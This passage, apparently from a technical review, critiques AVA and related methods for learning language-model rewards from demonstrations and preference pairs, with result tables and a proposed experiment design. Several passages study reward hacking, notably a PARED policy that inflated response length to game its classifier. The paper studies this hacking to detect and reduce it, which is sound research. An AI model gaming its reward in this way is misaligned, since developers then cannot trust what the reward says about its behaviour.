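| Helpful, GPT-2 | 69.39 | 71.37 | 72.37 | 69.75 |
| Helpful, BART | 67.56 | 72.37 | 74.84 | 69.15 |
| Summary, GPT-2 | 59.27 | 59.31 | 61.79 | 62.06 |
| Summary, BART | 59.27 | 56.91 | 64.31 | 59.00 |

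AVA-p beat both baselines in all six rows, although it led the Preference Transformer by only 0.01 points on Harmless with GPT-2. AVA-d, which was trained only on the chosen responses, beat Bradley-Terry in five rows and the Preference Transformer in three.

In the checklist attached to their preprint, Cai and colleagues say that they report no measures of variation and used no significance tests, so it is hard to know how many of these differences are real. As a rough guide, if two reward models disagree on a fifth of the pairs in a 2,000-pair test set, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is one percentage point, before allowing for variation between training runs. Five of AVA-p's six leads over Bradley-Terry are more than twice that size. Only one of AVA-d's five leads is, so it is safer to call AVA-d about as accurate as Bradley-Terry.

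That would still be a good result for a method that never sees a rejected response. But it does not show that developers can do without comparisons, because annotators had to compare two responses to choose which one to include. An expert writing from scratch would produce different text. It is also unclear how AVA-d recognises the better response. Chosen responses may share surface features, such as a typical length or a standard way of refusing. Ranking the responses in each pair by length alone, or by their log-probability under an SFT model, would show how much of the accuracy such features explain. Cai and colleagues report neither baseline.

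On Helpful, AVA-p's accuracy improved more with the size of the Flan-T5 model than either baseline's did. Three model sizes and one data set are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the largest model has fewer than a billion parameters.

They also combined the models for all six tasks into one ensemble per method and tested it on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of preference pairs on which random guessing scores 50. The Bradley-Terry ensemble scored 55.9 and the Preference Transformer 57.1. AVA-p again scored highest, at 59.8, but still misranked about four pairs in ten.

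### Which parts of AVA-p help

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of AVA-p one at a time. The averages in this table cover all six combinations of data set and starting model.

| Version | Helpful, BART | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Full AVA-p | 74.84 | 69.3 |
| No attention weights | 69.32 | 66.6 |
| No term for the gap in final rewards | 69.32 | 66.5 |
| No penalty on the probability of rejected responses | 69.15 | 66.8 |
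| New Q-value head instead of the pretrained one | 67.60 | 65.4 |
| No prior or consistency term | 65.38 | 64.8 |
| AVA-d | 69.15 | 66.8 |
| Bradley-Terry | 67.56 | 65.7 |

Removing the term for the gap in final rewards lowers AVA-p's accuracy on Helpful with BART from 74.84 to 69.32, a loss of 5.5 points from a 7.3-point lead over Bradley-Terry. The average loss is 2.8 points from a 3.6-point lead. Most of AVA-p's advantage therefore seems to depend on the kind of gap term that Cai and colleagues criticise in other methods.

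The prior and consistency terms seem to matter even more, since AVA-p falls below Bradley-Terry without them. This comparison is hard to interpret, however, because Cai and colleagues say the version without these terms keeps only the likelihood terms, which do not train the reward head. Either the gap term also remained, or the scores came from another part of the model.

AVA-p also performs slightly worse than Bradley-Terry when it has to learn a new Q-value head. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the pretrained output layer, which a Bradley-Terry reward model normally discards. Cai and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a Bradley-Terry model that keeps this layer and also trains on the chosen responses with SFT. If that model matched AVA-p, the distribution over rewards would not be needed to explain the improvement.

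A more serious problem is that some supposedly different versions have identical scores. Removing the attention weights and removing the gap term give the same accuracy to two decimal places in five of the six combinations. AVA-d also matches the version of AVA-p with no penalty on rejected responses in five of the six. The two pairs differ only on Summary with BART, by 0.31 and 0.35 points. Separately trained networks would rarely agree this closely. Somebody may have copied results into the wrong row, or a setting in the code may have had no effect.

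The mistake, if it is one, could affect the main findings. The version of AVA-p with no penalty on rejected responses still uses them in its gap term. If the scores listed for AVA-d came from that version, those results also depend on rejected responses. The drop from 74.84 to 69.32 might also be due to the attention weights rather than the gap term.

### Policies chosen or trained with the reward

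Accuracy on pairs matters mainly because developers use the reward to improve a policy. Each cell in the next table gives the percentages of comparisons that AVA-p won, tied and lost.

| AVA-p against | Harmless | Helpful | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Best-of-N* | | | |
| Random response | 43.0 / 17.4 / 39.6 | 26.1 / 50.4 / 23.5 | 60.2 / 0.8 / 39.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 28.8 / 42.6 / 28.6 | 13.2 / 76.1 / 10.7 | 34.6 / 34.5 / 30.9 |
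| Preference Transformer | 35.6 / 31.9 / 32.5 | 19.3 / 62.3 / 18.4 | 43.6 / 25.8 / 30.6 |
| *PPO* | | | |
| SFT | 42.5 / 23.4 / 34.1 | 23.3 / 58.8 / 18.0 | 73.8 / 1.4 / 24.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | 9.2 / 81.7 / 9.1 | 1.8 / 97.2 / 1.0 | 18.5 / 66.3 / 15.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 9.0 / 83.2 / 7.8 | 2.6 / 95.8 / 1.6 | 33.9 / 34.6 / 31.5 |
| *Direct training* | | | |
| SFT | 37.1 / 28.9 / 34.0 | 22.5 / 59.6 / 17.9 | 59.0 / 7.3 / 33.7 |
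| DPO | 13.7 / 73.8 / 12.5 | 14.4 / 72.4 / 13.2 | 44.9 / 11.0 / 44.1 |

AVA-p won more often than it lost in all 15 comparisons with the three gap-based methods. This is some evidence of a real advantage, but weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would give, because some comparisons share the same reward models. The advantage is also small, with a median difference of 1.2 percentage points between win and loss rates. In nine of the comparisons, more than half of the results were ties.

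With PPO on Helpful, AVA-p tied with Bradley-Terry in 97.2 per cent of comparisons. At the observed rates, AVA-p would win 18 and lose 10 of 1,000 comparisons. Flipping a fair coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.

The results may be close partly because the rewards had little effect on the responses. On Harmless, a response selected with AVA-p's reward beat a random response 43.0 per cent of the time and lost 39.6 per cent of the time. When selection helps this little, two reward models cannot differ much in how much they help. Llama 2's chat version had also already been trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, which left less to improve.

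The larger wins over SFT are not evidence against gap-based training, because PPO with a Bradley-Terry reward may have beaten SFT by almost as much. They also do not show that PPO improved the original chat model, because SFT on older chatbot replies could have made Llama 2 worse, and the PPO and direct-training comparisons do not include the model as Meta released it.

For direct training, Cai and colleagues concede "little improvement over the DPO baseline in most tasks". On summaries, the win rate was 44.9 per cent and the loss rate 44.1 per cent.

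AVA-d did better in one of its two tests on sets that contain only demonstrations.

| AVA-d against | General instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1 / 7.2 / 34.7 | 47.0 / 9.7 / 43.3 |
| DPO on AfD's pairs | 57.2 / 6.9 / 35.9 | 44.3 / 11.4 / 44.3 |
| AVA-p on AfD's pairs | 56.5 / 7.1 / 36.4 | 45.4 / 11.4 / 43.1 |

AVA-d's 23-point margin over SFT on general instructions is the paper's best evidence for learning a reward from demonstrations. AVA-d is meant to be SFT plus the prior and consistency terms, so those terms are the natural explanation for the margin. However, if the experiments used the printed formula for Q-values, the SFT part changed too. In mathematics, AVA-d's margin over SFT is only four points, and AVA-d and DPO won equally often.

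### Later experiments with related objectives

The nearest follow-up, *X-KD*, still used small models. Cai and Yuan added AVA's prior and consistency terms to three existing distillation methods and trained T5 students of 77 million and 250 million parameters on summarising, translation and school mathematics. Scores rose in 17 of 18 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. Most gains were tiny, for example from 26.15 to 26.23 on a standard translation score. The largest gain was in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 9.17 to 10.53 per cent, about 18 more correct answers out of 1,319.

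Cai and Yuan also used Llama 2 as the teacher and had GPT-4 compare the resulting students. The students trained with the extra terms won 48.3 per cent of comparisons on summaries and lost 43.0 per cent. The figures were 43.8 and 42.6 per cent for translation, and 48.9 and 48.3 per cent for mathematics. These experiments suggest that the extra terms may help slightly, but do not test a reward model or compare demonstrations with preference pairs.

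Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, compare the two kinds of data, though only in simulated grids and control tasks. They extend AVRIL so that the same reward network can learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or a supervisor's decision to stop the agent. In one experiment, they gave each kind of data the same nominal budget but capped the number of demonstrations. The table shows averages over ten runs, with standard errors. A return of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy. The distance from the true reward excludes harmless differences such as shaping and scale, and lower is better.

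| Task | Return, comparisons | Return, demonstrations | Distance, comparisons | Distance, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 59.0 ± 10.4 | 45.4 ± 9.5 | 0.612 ± 0.018 | 0.660 ± 0.023 |
| Sparse grid | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 60.7 ± 11.0 | 0.424 ± 0.048 | 0.558 ± 0.023 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 ± 6.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 | 0.633 ± 0.006 | 0.705 ± 0.003 |
| Spacecraft landing | 47.5 ± 4.8 | 115.7 ± 0.2 | not reported | not reported |

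Comparisons recovered the reward better in all three grids, but demonstrations led to a far better landing policy. The better kind of data therefore depends on the task, even with the same kind of posterior.

Baur and colleagues also tested the method on simulated people who were much less reliable than it assumes. In the cliff grid, with all four kinds of data, the return fell from 100 to 90 when the comparisons were unreliable and to 38 when the demonstrations were. Because all the data were simulated, the experiment cannot show how often real experts are this unreliable.

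### An experiment that would separate the causes

AVA-p differs from Bradley-Terry in its prior, its token-level rewards and its training of a policy alongside the reward. AVA-d also uses different data. The existing experiments do not show which of these differences helps. Cai and colleagues also did not test the three claims that matter most for a Bayesian reward model: that its uncertainty is well calibrated, that the variance is useful for some decision, and that the reward resists hacking as optimisation pressure grows. Calibration is a particular concern because Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's reward distribution stayed centred near zero almost everywhere in a small grid and was extremely sensitive to the weight λ.

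A better experiment could start with a known reward. Researchers would treat a strong existing reward model's scores as the truth and generate 64 responses to each prompt. A simulated expert would produce a demonstration by picking one of the 64 with Boltzmann probabilities, and a simulated annotator with the same β would produce a preference pair by choosing between two of the responses. Both kinds of data would then reflect the same preferences and the same reliability, and the denominator of the demonstration likelihood could be computed exactly because it would have only 64 terms.

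The researchers would then train the same network under all eight combinations of three choices.

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Demonstrations | Preference pairs |
| Reward | One for each token, added up | One for the whole response |
| Prior | Normal prior, with a fitted posterior | No prior, with a point estimate |

A model trained on pairs, with one reward per response and no prior, is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Changing one of these choices at a time would show its effect, and testing every combination would show whether, for example, a prior helps only when the data are demonstrations.

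AVA gives each token's reward a standard normal prior, so the sum of 100 independent token rewards has a standard deviation of 10. A standard normal prior on the whole response's reward would be far stricter. To separate the effect of token-level rewards from that of the prior's strength, researchers could give each of n token rewards a variance of 1/n, so that the total has a variance of 1 in both cases.

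The amount of data is harder to equalise. A choice among 64 responses can convey up to six bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a choice between two. The researchers should therefore plot accuracy against the number of examples instead of comparing the methods at a single dataset size.

Three more models would test the joint training: AVA-d and AVA-p with a consistent formula for Q-values, and a Bradley-Terry model with an added SFT term. If the Bradley-Terry model matched AVA-p, the benefit would come from continuing to train the network as a language model. If AVA-p still did better than both that model and the version with pairs, token rewards and a prior, the most likely explanation would be the link between Q-values and rewards.

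Token-level rewards could also help when PPO later uses them to train a policy. *Beyond Imitation* offers a way to isolate this effect by training one policy with the reward for each token and another with the same total given at the end. Its experiments used models of four to eight billion parameters, so the comparison is practical for models much larger than GPT-2.

Because the true reward is known, the researchers could measure calibration directly by counting how often a 90 per cent credible interval contains the true difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The test should use differences because neither kind of data determines the level of the rewards. To give intervals for these differences, the posterior would need to include correlations between the rewards.

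To test for reward hacking, the researchers would raise N in best-of-N from 1 to several hundred and plot the true reward of the selected response. If the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, the policy would be exploiting errors in the reward model. They could then repeat the test, selecting responses by the mean reward minus a multiple of its standard deviation. If the true reward fell less, the variance would be useful for reducing reward hacking. The researchers should also run the test with PPO, gradually lowering the KL penalty, because PPO can find responses that sampling would almost never produce.

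Each model would need several training runs and a larger test set. If two models disagreed on a fifth of 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would fall to 0.45 points. A current benchmark would also help. Most tasks in *RewardBench 2* (2025) require choosing the best of four responses, so guessing scores only 25 per cent on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and that RewardBench 2 scores track best-of-N and PPO results more closely than scores on earlier benchmarks do.

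Simulated experts follow the Boltzmann formula by construction, which favours any method that assumes it, so the most promising versions would need a second test with people. The same people could write answers to some prompts and compare pairs of answers to others, with equal paid time for each task. Fixing the time would also measure the cost of demonstrations, which a comparison using equal numbers of examples leaves out. The researchers could judge the resulting policies as in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026), which shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders, counts the pair as a tie if the two verdicts differ, and reports 95 per cent intervals.

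## Rewards learned from demonstrations without a posterior

AVA-d learns a distribution over rewards from demonstrations, but several other methods learn a single reward function from the same kind of data. Experiments on most of these methods used models of three to eight billion parameters, much larger than the GPT-2 and BART reward models in AVA's experiments. If a single reward function brings the same benefit, that benefit doesn't depend on a posterior.

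### Reward and policy as two nested problems

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning to SFT data with their method, Reward-learning Fine-Tune. Zeng and colleagues, whose October 2026 survey shares several authors with that paper, state the method as two nested problems. The outer problem is to find the reward function r that maximises the average of

log π_r(y | x)

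over the demonstrations, where x is the prompt and y the expert's response. The inner problem defines π_r as the policy that maximises the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference model.

The solution to the inner problem, which DPO also uses, is π_r(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / τ). If the reference model gives every response the same probability, this is the Boltzmann likelihood for whole responses with β = 1/τ. In that case the method returns the peak of the posterior under a uniform prior, as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning does.

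Finding the best policy for every candidate reward would bring back the planning problem that slowed PolicyWalk. The gradient of the outer problem suggests a cheaper procedure. For one demonstration it is

(1/τ) × [∇r(x, y) − average of ∇r(x, y') over responses y' from π_r],

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the reward model's weights. Each step raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the rewards of responses that the current policy writes.

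In the three-response example, suppose all rewards start at zero, the reference model is uniform, τ is 1 and every demonstration is A. The policy writes A a third of the time, so a step of size 1 raises the reward of A by 2/3 and lowers those of B and C by 1/3. The best policy for these new rewards writes A 58 per cent of the time, and a second step raises that to 72 per cent. The steps keep getting smaller but never reach zero, because a larger gap between the reward of A and those of B and C always fits the data better.

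For language models, Zeng and colleagues describe an alternating algorithm.

1. The current model writes responses to the demonstrated prompts.
2. The training program adjusts the reward model so that each demonstration scores higher than the model's own response.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy on the new reward, with the usual KL penalty.
4. The program returns to step 1.

Using the plain difference in rewards as the objective in step 2 would let the rewards grow without limit, so the program uses a logistic loss instead. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own response as the rejected one. No annotator compares the two responses. The method assumes that the expert's response is better, which is no longer true once the model writes better answers than the expert.

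The nested problem has the same objective as SFT, but requires the policy to be the best one for some reward function. If the reward function could take any value for any response, this requirement would exclude almost no policies. The reward τ log(π / π_ref) makes any policy π the best one, as long as the reference model gives some probability to every response that π might produce. Both methods would then have the same ideal solution, so any advantage over SFT must come from how a reward network generalises between responses, or from training on the model's own samples.

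Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT on the same dialogues. They compared it with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains the policy directly on the same pairs, as DPO does, without a separate reward model. The scores are from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with answers graded from 1 to 10.

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
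|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Reward and policy in turn | 6.33 | 6.60 |

Both methods improved on the starting model's score of 5.37 in the first round, and the difference of 0.17 between them is small for 80 questions. The gap is clear in the second round, but SPIN's fall to 3.29 looks more like a failed training run than a typical result.

The same reward model can also learn from preference pairs if the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for the pairs is added to the loss for demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues report an average RewardBench score of 72.6 with both losses, compared with 71.2 when training on pairs alone. The reasoning category accounts for all the gain, rising from 69.2 to 76.8. AVA-p also gains from combining imitation with comparison, and Zeng and colleagues' result suggests that a point estimate can too.

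### A classifier as the reward

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes a simpler procedure called Alignment from Demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar train a classifier once to distinguish good responses from the initial model's responses, and use the classifier's raw score as the reward. They argue that demonstrations are less noisy than preference labels, and that organisations could use private records of expert behaviour that they can't show to outside annotators.

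A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of response has the raw score

log [probability of the response among the positives / its probability among the negatives].

If the expert's rewards are (2, 0, 0) and the model writes A, B and C equally often, these scores are the same log-ratios as in the DPO example, so the gaps between them match the gaps between the expert's rewards. But if the model imitates the expert perfectly, every score is zero. The learned reward measures how the expert differs from a particular model, so it recovers the expert's preferences only if that model writes every response equally often.

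Sun and van der Schaar warn that the obvious training data, with demonstrations as positives and the initial model's samples as negatives, teaches the classifier to recognise who wrote an answer. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, whose characteristic verbs and formatting are easier to detect than helpfulness. Using the fine-tuned model's samples as negatives makes this worse, because they are closer in quality to GPT-4's answers and most of the remaining difference is style.

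They solve this by leaving the demonstrations out of the classifier's data. They train the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then use the fine-tuned model's samples as positives and the initial model's samples as negatives. Both sets come from versions of one model, so they differ mainly in what SFT changed. The drawback is that the reward can't capture anything about the expert that the model didn't learn during SFT. In best-of-N tests scored by publicly available reward models, this version did better than the two that used demonstrations directly.

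Sun and van der Schaar also compared it with a reward model trained on human preference pairs. They used GPT-2 for harmlessness and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. GPT-4 judged the responses that each reward selected.

| Comparison | Harmless: win / tie / loss | Helpful: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against preference reward | 42.2 / 35.1 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 29.8 / 38.3 |
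| Demonstration reward against SFT alone | 67.7 / 14.7 / 17.6 | 93.2 / 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Preference reward against SFT alone | 48.6 / 26.0 / 25.4 | 94.3 / 3.6 / 2.1 |

The demonstration reward was clearly better on one task and somewhat worse on the other, a good result for a method that uses no preference pairs. But the test favours this method, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outcome, while people labelled the preference pairs. A fairer test would use human judges, or preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

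Cai and colleagues compared AVA-d with Alignment from Demonstrations, but their comparison used DPO on pairs built from demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether AVA-d's reward is better than this classifier's.

### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

It may not even be necessary to train a reward model. The proof in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn, a method from 2021, shows why. Without discounting, and with no penalty on the size of the rewards, IQ-Learn maximises the average over demonstrations of

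Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s')] − V(s₀), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

The first sum runs over the tokens of the response, s₀ is the prompt, and V(s) is the soft value of state s. The expression in square brackets is an implied reward, which uses the next state's soft value instead of the next action's Q-value.

The corresponding policy is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, so log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting this into the objective gives the log-probabilities of the tokens plus a series of soft values. The intermediate soft values cancel in pairs, and V(s₀) cancels with the objective's final term. If the value at the end of the text is zero, only the sum of the log-probabilities remains, which is the SFT objective.

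Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and then "blue" 0.6, and the answer ends there. Suppose also that the soft value is 2 at the prompt and 1 after "is". The Q-values are then 1.89 and 0.49, and the implied rewards are 0.89 and 0.49. The sum of the rewards minus the prompt's soft value is −0.62, the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.6. If the soft value after "is" were 5, the implied rewards would be −3.11 and 4.49, but their sum would be the same.

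A model trained with SFT therefore contains a reward for every token, but SFT does not determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens.

*Beyond Imitation* also has a theorem that bounds the reward error by a multiple of the policy error. The theorem requires a penalty that grows fast enough as rewards move away from their best values. The equivalence with SFT assumes no such penalty, so the theorem does not cover the reward extracted from an SFT model.

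To choose a division, *Beyond Imitation* sets the reward of each token to

log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. The first term alone is a valid reward in theory, because it differs from the original one only by shaping. In practice, it favours short answers, since every additional token has a negative log-probability. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probability largely removes this bias. A token then earns a high reward if the second half of training made it more probable.

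The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models. Each model went through SFT and then further training on the same prompts with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, averaged over three sets of instructions. GPT-4o was the judge, and ties count as half a win.

| Model | Reward for each token | Same total at the end | No halfway baseline | SPIN |
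|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 61.9 | 59.7 | 47.4 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 57.4 | 54.8 | 45.7 | 54.8 |
| Mistral, 7B | 60.3 | 47.9 | 42.5 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 64.1 | 62.7 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

All four models did better with token-level rewards than with the same total reward given at the end, by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for three of them and 12 for Mistral. This is more direct evidence for token-level rewards than AVA's experiments, because the two versions differ only in the timing of the reward. It also shows that a developer can get token-level rewards without a posterior, a reward network or preference pairs.

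### Going further in the direction of fine-tuning

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same reward, but compares the SFT model with the original pretrained model instead of a halfway copy. It adds up the log-ratios and gives the total as the reward at the end of the response. A perfect version of Sun and van der Schaar's classifier would produce the same number, because it also compares a model after SFT with the model before it. Self-Rewarding PPO calculates the number from the two models' probabilities, so it doesn't need to train a classifier.

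A model can improve by training on a reward taken from itself, as the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows. Suppose SFT raised the probability of one of two responses from 0.2 to 0.4, so the other fell from 0.8 to 0.6. With the SFT model as the reference and a penalty weight of 0.5, one of the values that Zhang and colleagues used, the best policy gives the two responses probabilities proportional to 0.4 × 2² and 0.6 × 0.75². The first response's probability therefore rises from 0.4 to about 0.83.

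Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore continues in the direction that SFT started. This helps if SFT stopped too early, or if the expert's less frequent responses were mostly mistakes. But the method overshoots if the expert writes the first response 40 per cent of the time because both are good, and the reward can't be used to tell these cases apart.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a mixture of 326,000 demonstrations, then ran PPO on prompts from another data set without using its answers. The average score on four benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, science questions and conversation rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4 after PPO. More SFT on the same demonstrations lowered the average to 24.2, and SPIN lowered it to 28.3. With Llama 3, instruction-following accuracy rose from 28.4 to 41.5 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for PPO with a publicly available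 reward model trained on preferences.

Any reward model trained on demonstrations can use prompts without answers, which is an important advantage over SFT. But some of the gains may come from longer answers. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 GPT-4 demonstrations before running PPO. Llama 3's win rate on a conversation benchmark then rose from 14.3 to 23.5 per cent with PPO, but its length-corrected win rate fell slightly, from 19.7 to 19.2 per cent.

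Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the reward token by token, but problems with response length complicated training. *Beyond Imitation* avoided these problems with its halfway baseline, and found that baselines from earlier in training worked less well. Token-level rewards therefore seem to depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

### Rewards for chains of reasoning

A correct answer can follow from unsound reasoning, so a reward for individual steps would be especially useful in reasoning tasks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a classifier on worked solutions and alternates updates to the classifier with reinforcement learning on the policy. It compares three versions, which train the classifier at only the last token (sparse), every 15th token (interval) or every token (dense).

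The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and MedReason covers medicine. In the last column, the reward comes from a program that checks answers against the correct ones.

| Task and model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
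| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
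| MedReason, Qwen 3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparse version beat SFT in seven of the nine settings, the interval version in six and the dense version in four. All the large gains were in school mathematics. In the other settings, the sparse version had four wins of 0.4 to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

Fanconi and colleagues attribute the dense version's instability to the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. AVA could have the same problem, since it also learns a reward for every token. But Fanconi and colleagues average the token rewards over each response during reinforcement learning, so every token gets the same credit. Their failures therefore show that dense rewards are hard to learn, and don't contradict the finding in *Beyond Imitation* that token-level credit helps.

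The method also needs more than examples of good reasoning. To stop the classifier from learning the expert's style, Fanconi and colleagues count a model's solution as a positive example if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and as a negative example otherwise. They also add expert solutions with deliberate errors as negatives. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy on GSM8K was 56 per cent with the agreement rule and 31 per cent without it. When the expert is right, this rule performs the same check as the answer checker, which gave better results in all nine settings. The rule can't be used for tasks with no final answer to compare, such as writing an e-mail to a professor.

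The learned reward can also help to select solutions and find errors. Choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 was more accurate than choosing one at random in 26 of 27 tests. To test error-finding, Fanconi and colleagues inserted one wrong number or operator into correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in the dense reward. This drop was within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, against about 12 per cent by chance. The classifier had seen the same kinds of artificial error during training, so it may find natural mistakes less reliably.

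### A reward with eight features

To address the problem of classifiers that detect style, Wiliński and colleagues restrict the classifier's inputs. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a larger language model, the length, and the proportions of several topics. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the current policy's responses using 44 terms, which are the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The developer can read the weight of each term.

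The main experiment used 4,000 GPT-5.1 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows win rates against the original model, without ties.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% |
| SFT, then DPO with demonstrations as chosen responses | 82.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
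| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |

PARED added almost seven points to SFT, using the same demonstrations. It also did much better than maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, which suggests that the demonstrations helped to weight the features. On a Gemma model, however, maximising the scores directly did better, reaching 75.9 per cent against 61.8 for PARED after SFT. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores also depend on another model's judgement, so the demonstrations are not the only source of information about quality.

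Wiliński and colleagues examined a case of reward hacking. When they trained the classifier once and left it unchanged, it gave positive weights to length and squared length. The policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For adult readers, these two terms alone multiply the longer response's odds of being classified as a demonstration by about 11. The win rate was 58.1 per cent, far below that of SFT alone. Retraining the classifier on recent responses kept the average length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7 per cent even when the classifier stayed fixed.

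A classifier that recognises demonstrations well may still be poor at choosing between a model's responses. PARED's classifiers gave a random demonstration a higher score than a random model response 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. But when the same classifiers chose the best of 16 responses, their choice beat a random one in only 58 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. This may be partly because the 16 responses were often similar.

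In safety data, common hazards can crowd out rare ones. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, train a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm, using a balanced set of demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, their method, DR-IRL, adjusts the reward according to task difficulty, which it estimates from the similarity between texts and the gaps between rewards. Cheng and colleagues report that DR-IRL was safer than all the methods they compared it with and remained useful. Balancing the data can help with rare hazards, but the reward models still don't show which category's reward is most uncertain.

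### What a posterior would add

None of these methods needs people to compare responses. This advantage over Bradley-Terry training comes from using demonstrations and doesn't require a posterior. The table compares the methods on two other benefits that Cai and colleagues claim for AVA.

| Method | Reward for each token | Reward and policy trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | No | Yes, in turn |
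| Alignment from Demonstrations | No | No |
| *Beyond Imitation* | Yes | Both come from SFT |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | Tried, with length problems | Both come from SFT |
| Fanconi and colleagues' method | In the dense version | Yes, in turn |
| PARED | No | Yes, in turn |

These methods don't measure how strongly the demonstrations support the learned reward. A developer therefore can't use them to identify prompts that need more demonstrations, or to make the policy cautious where the reward is poorly supported. The methods also have no explicit prior, so a developer has to add knowledge about plausible rewards in other ways, such as by choosing the features in PARED.

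AVA doesn't clearly provide these benefits either, since the weight λ largely determines the width of its distribution. PARED would be a better test. Its reward has only 44 weights and a constant, so standard methods can approximate their posterior well. In the length-hacking experiment, the policy moved to responses nearly three times as long as the average demonstration. The classifier had fewer examples at those lengths, and small errors in the weights for length matter more there, so the reward's posterior standard deviation should have grown as the responses got longer. Subtracting a multiple of it from the reward might have stopped this growth in length earlier, without retraining the classifier.

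## Posteriors over rewards fitted to pairs

Preference pairs can also produce a posterior over rewards. The Alignment Auditor, which Bou and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, infers a distribution over the objectives that could explain a language model's behaviour. They call this Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but the method learns from pairs with the Bradley-Terry likelihood and doesn't model how an expert picks one response from everything it could have written.

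### Pairs from two versions of a model

Bou and colleagues tested the method on models whose objective they knew. The baseline was a small language model, and the expert was a copy of it that they trained with PPO to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Both models continued the same prompts by about 20 tokens, and the expert's continuation counted as the chosen response in each pair.

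The labels record only which version wrote each text, and nobody judged the individual pairs. Most of the baselines' text was harmless, with only 12 to 26 per cent of continuations toxic even on high-risk prompts. If the test pairs were similar, a reward that could only distinguish toxic from non-toxic text would separate at most 26 per cent of the pairs and have to guess the rest, for an accuracy of at most 63 per cent. With the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the learned reward ordered 75 per cent correctly, so it probably also used finer differences in toxicity or style.

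The reward of a text o is a weighted sum of features:

R(o) = θ₁ φ₁(o) + θ₂ φ₂(o) + …

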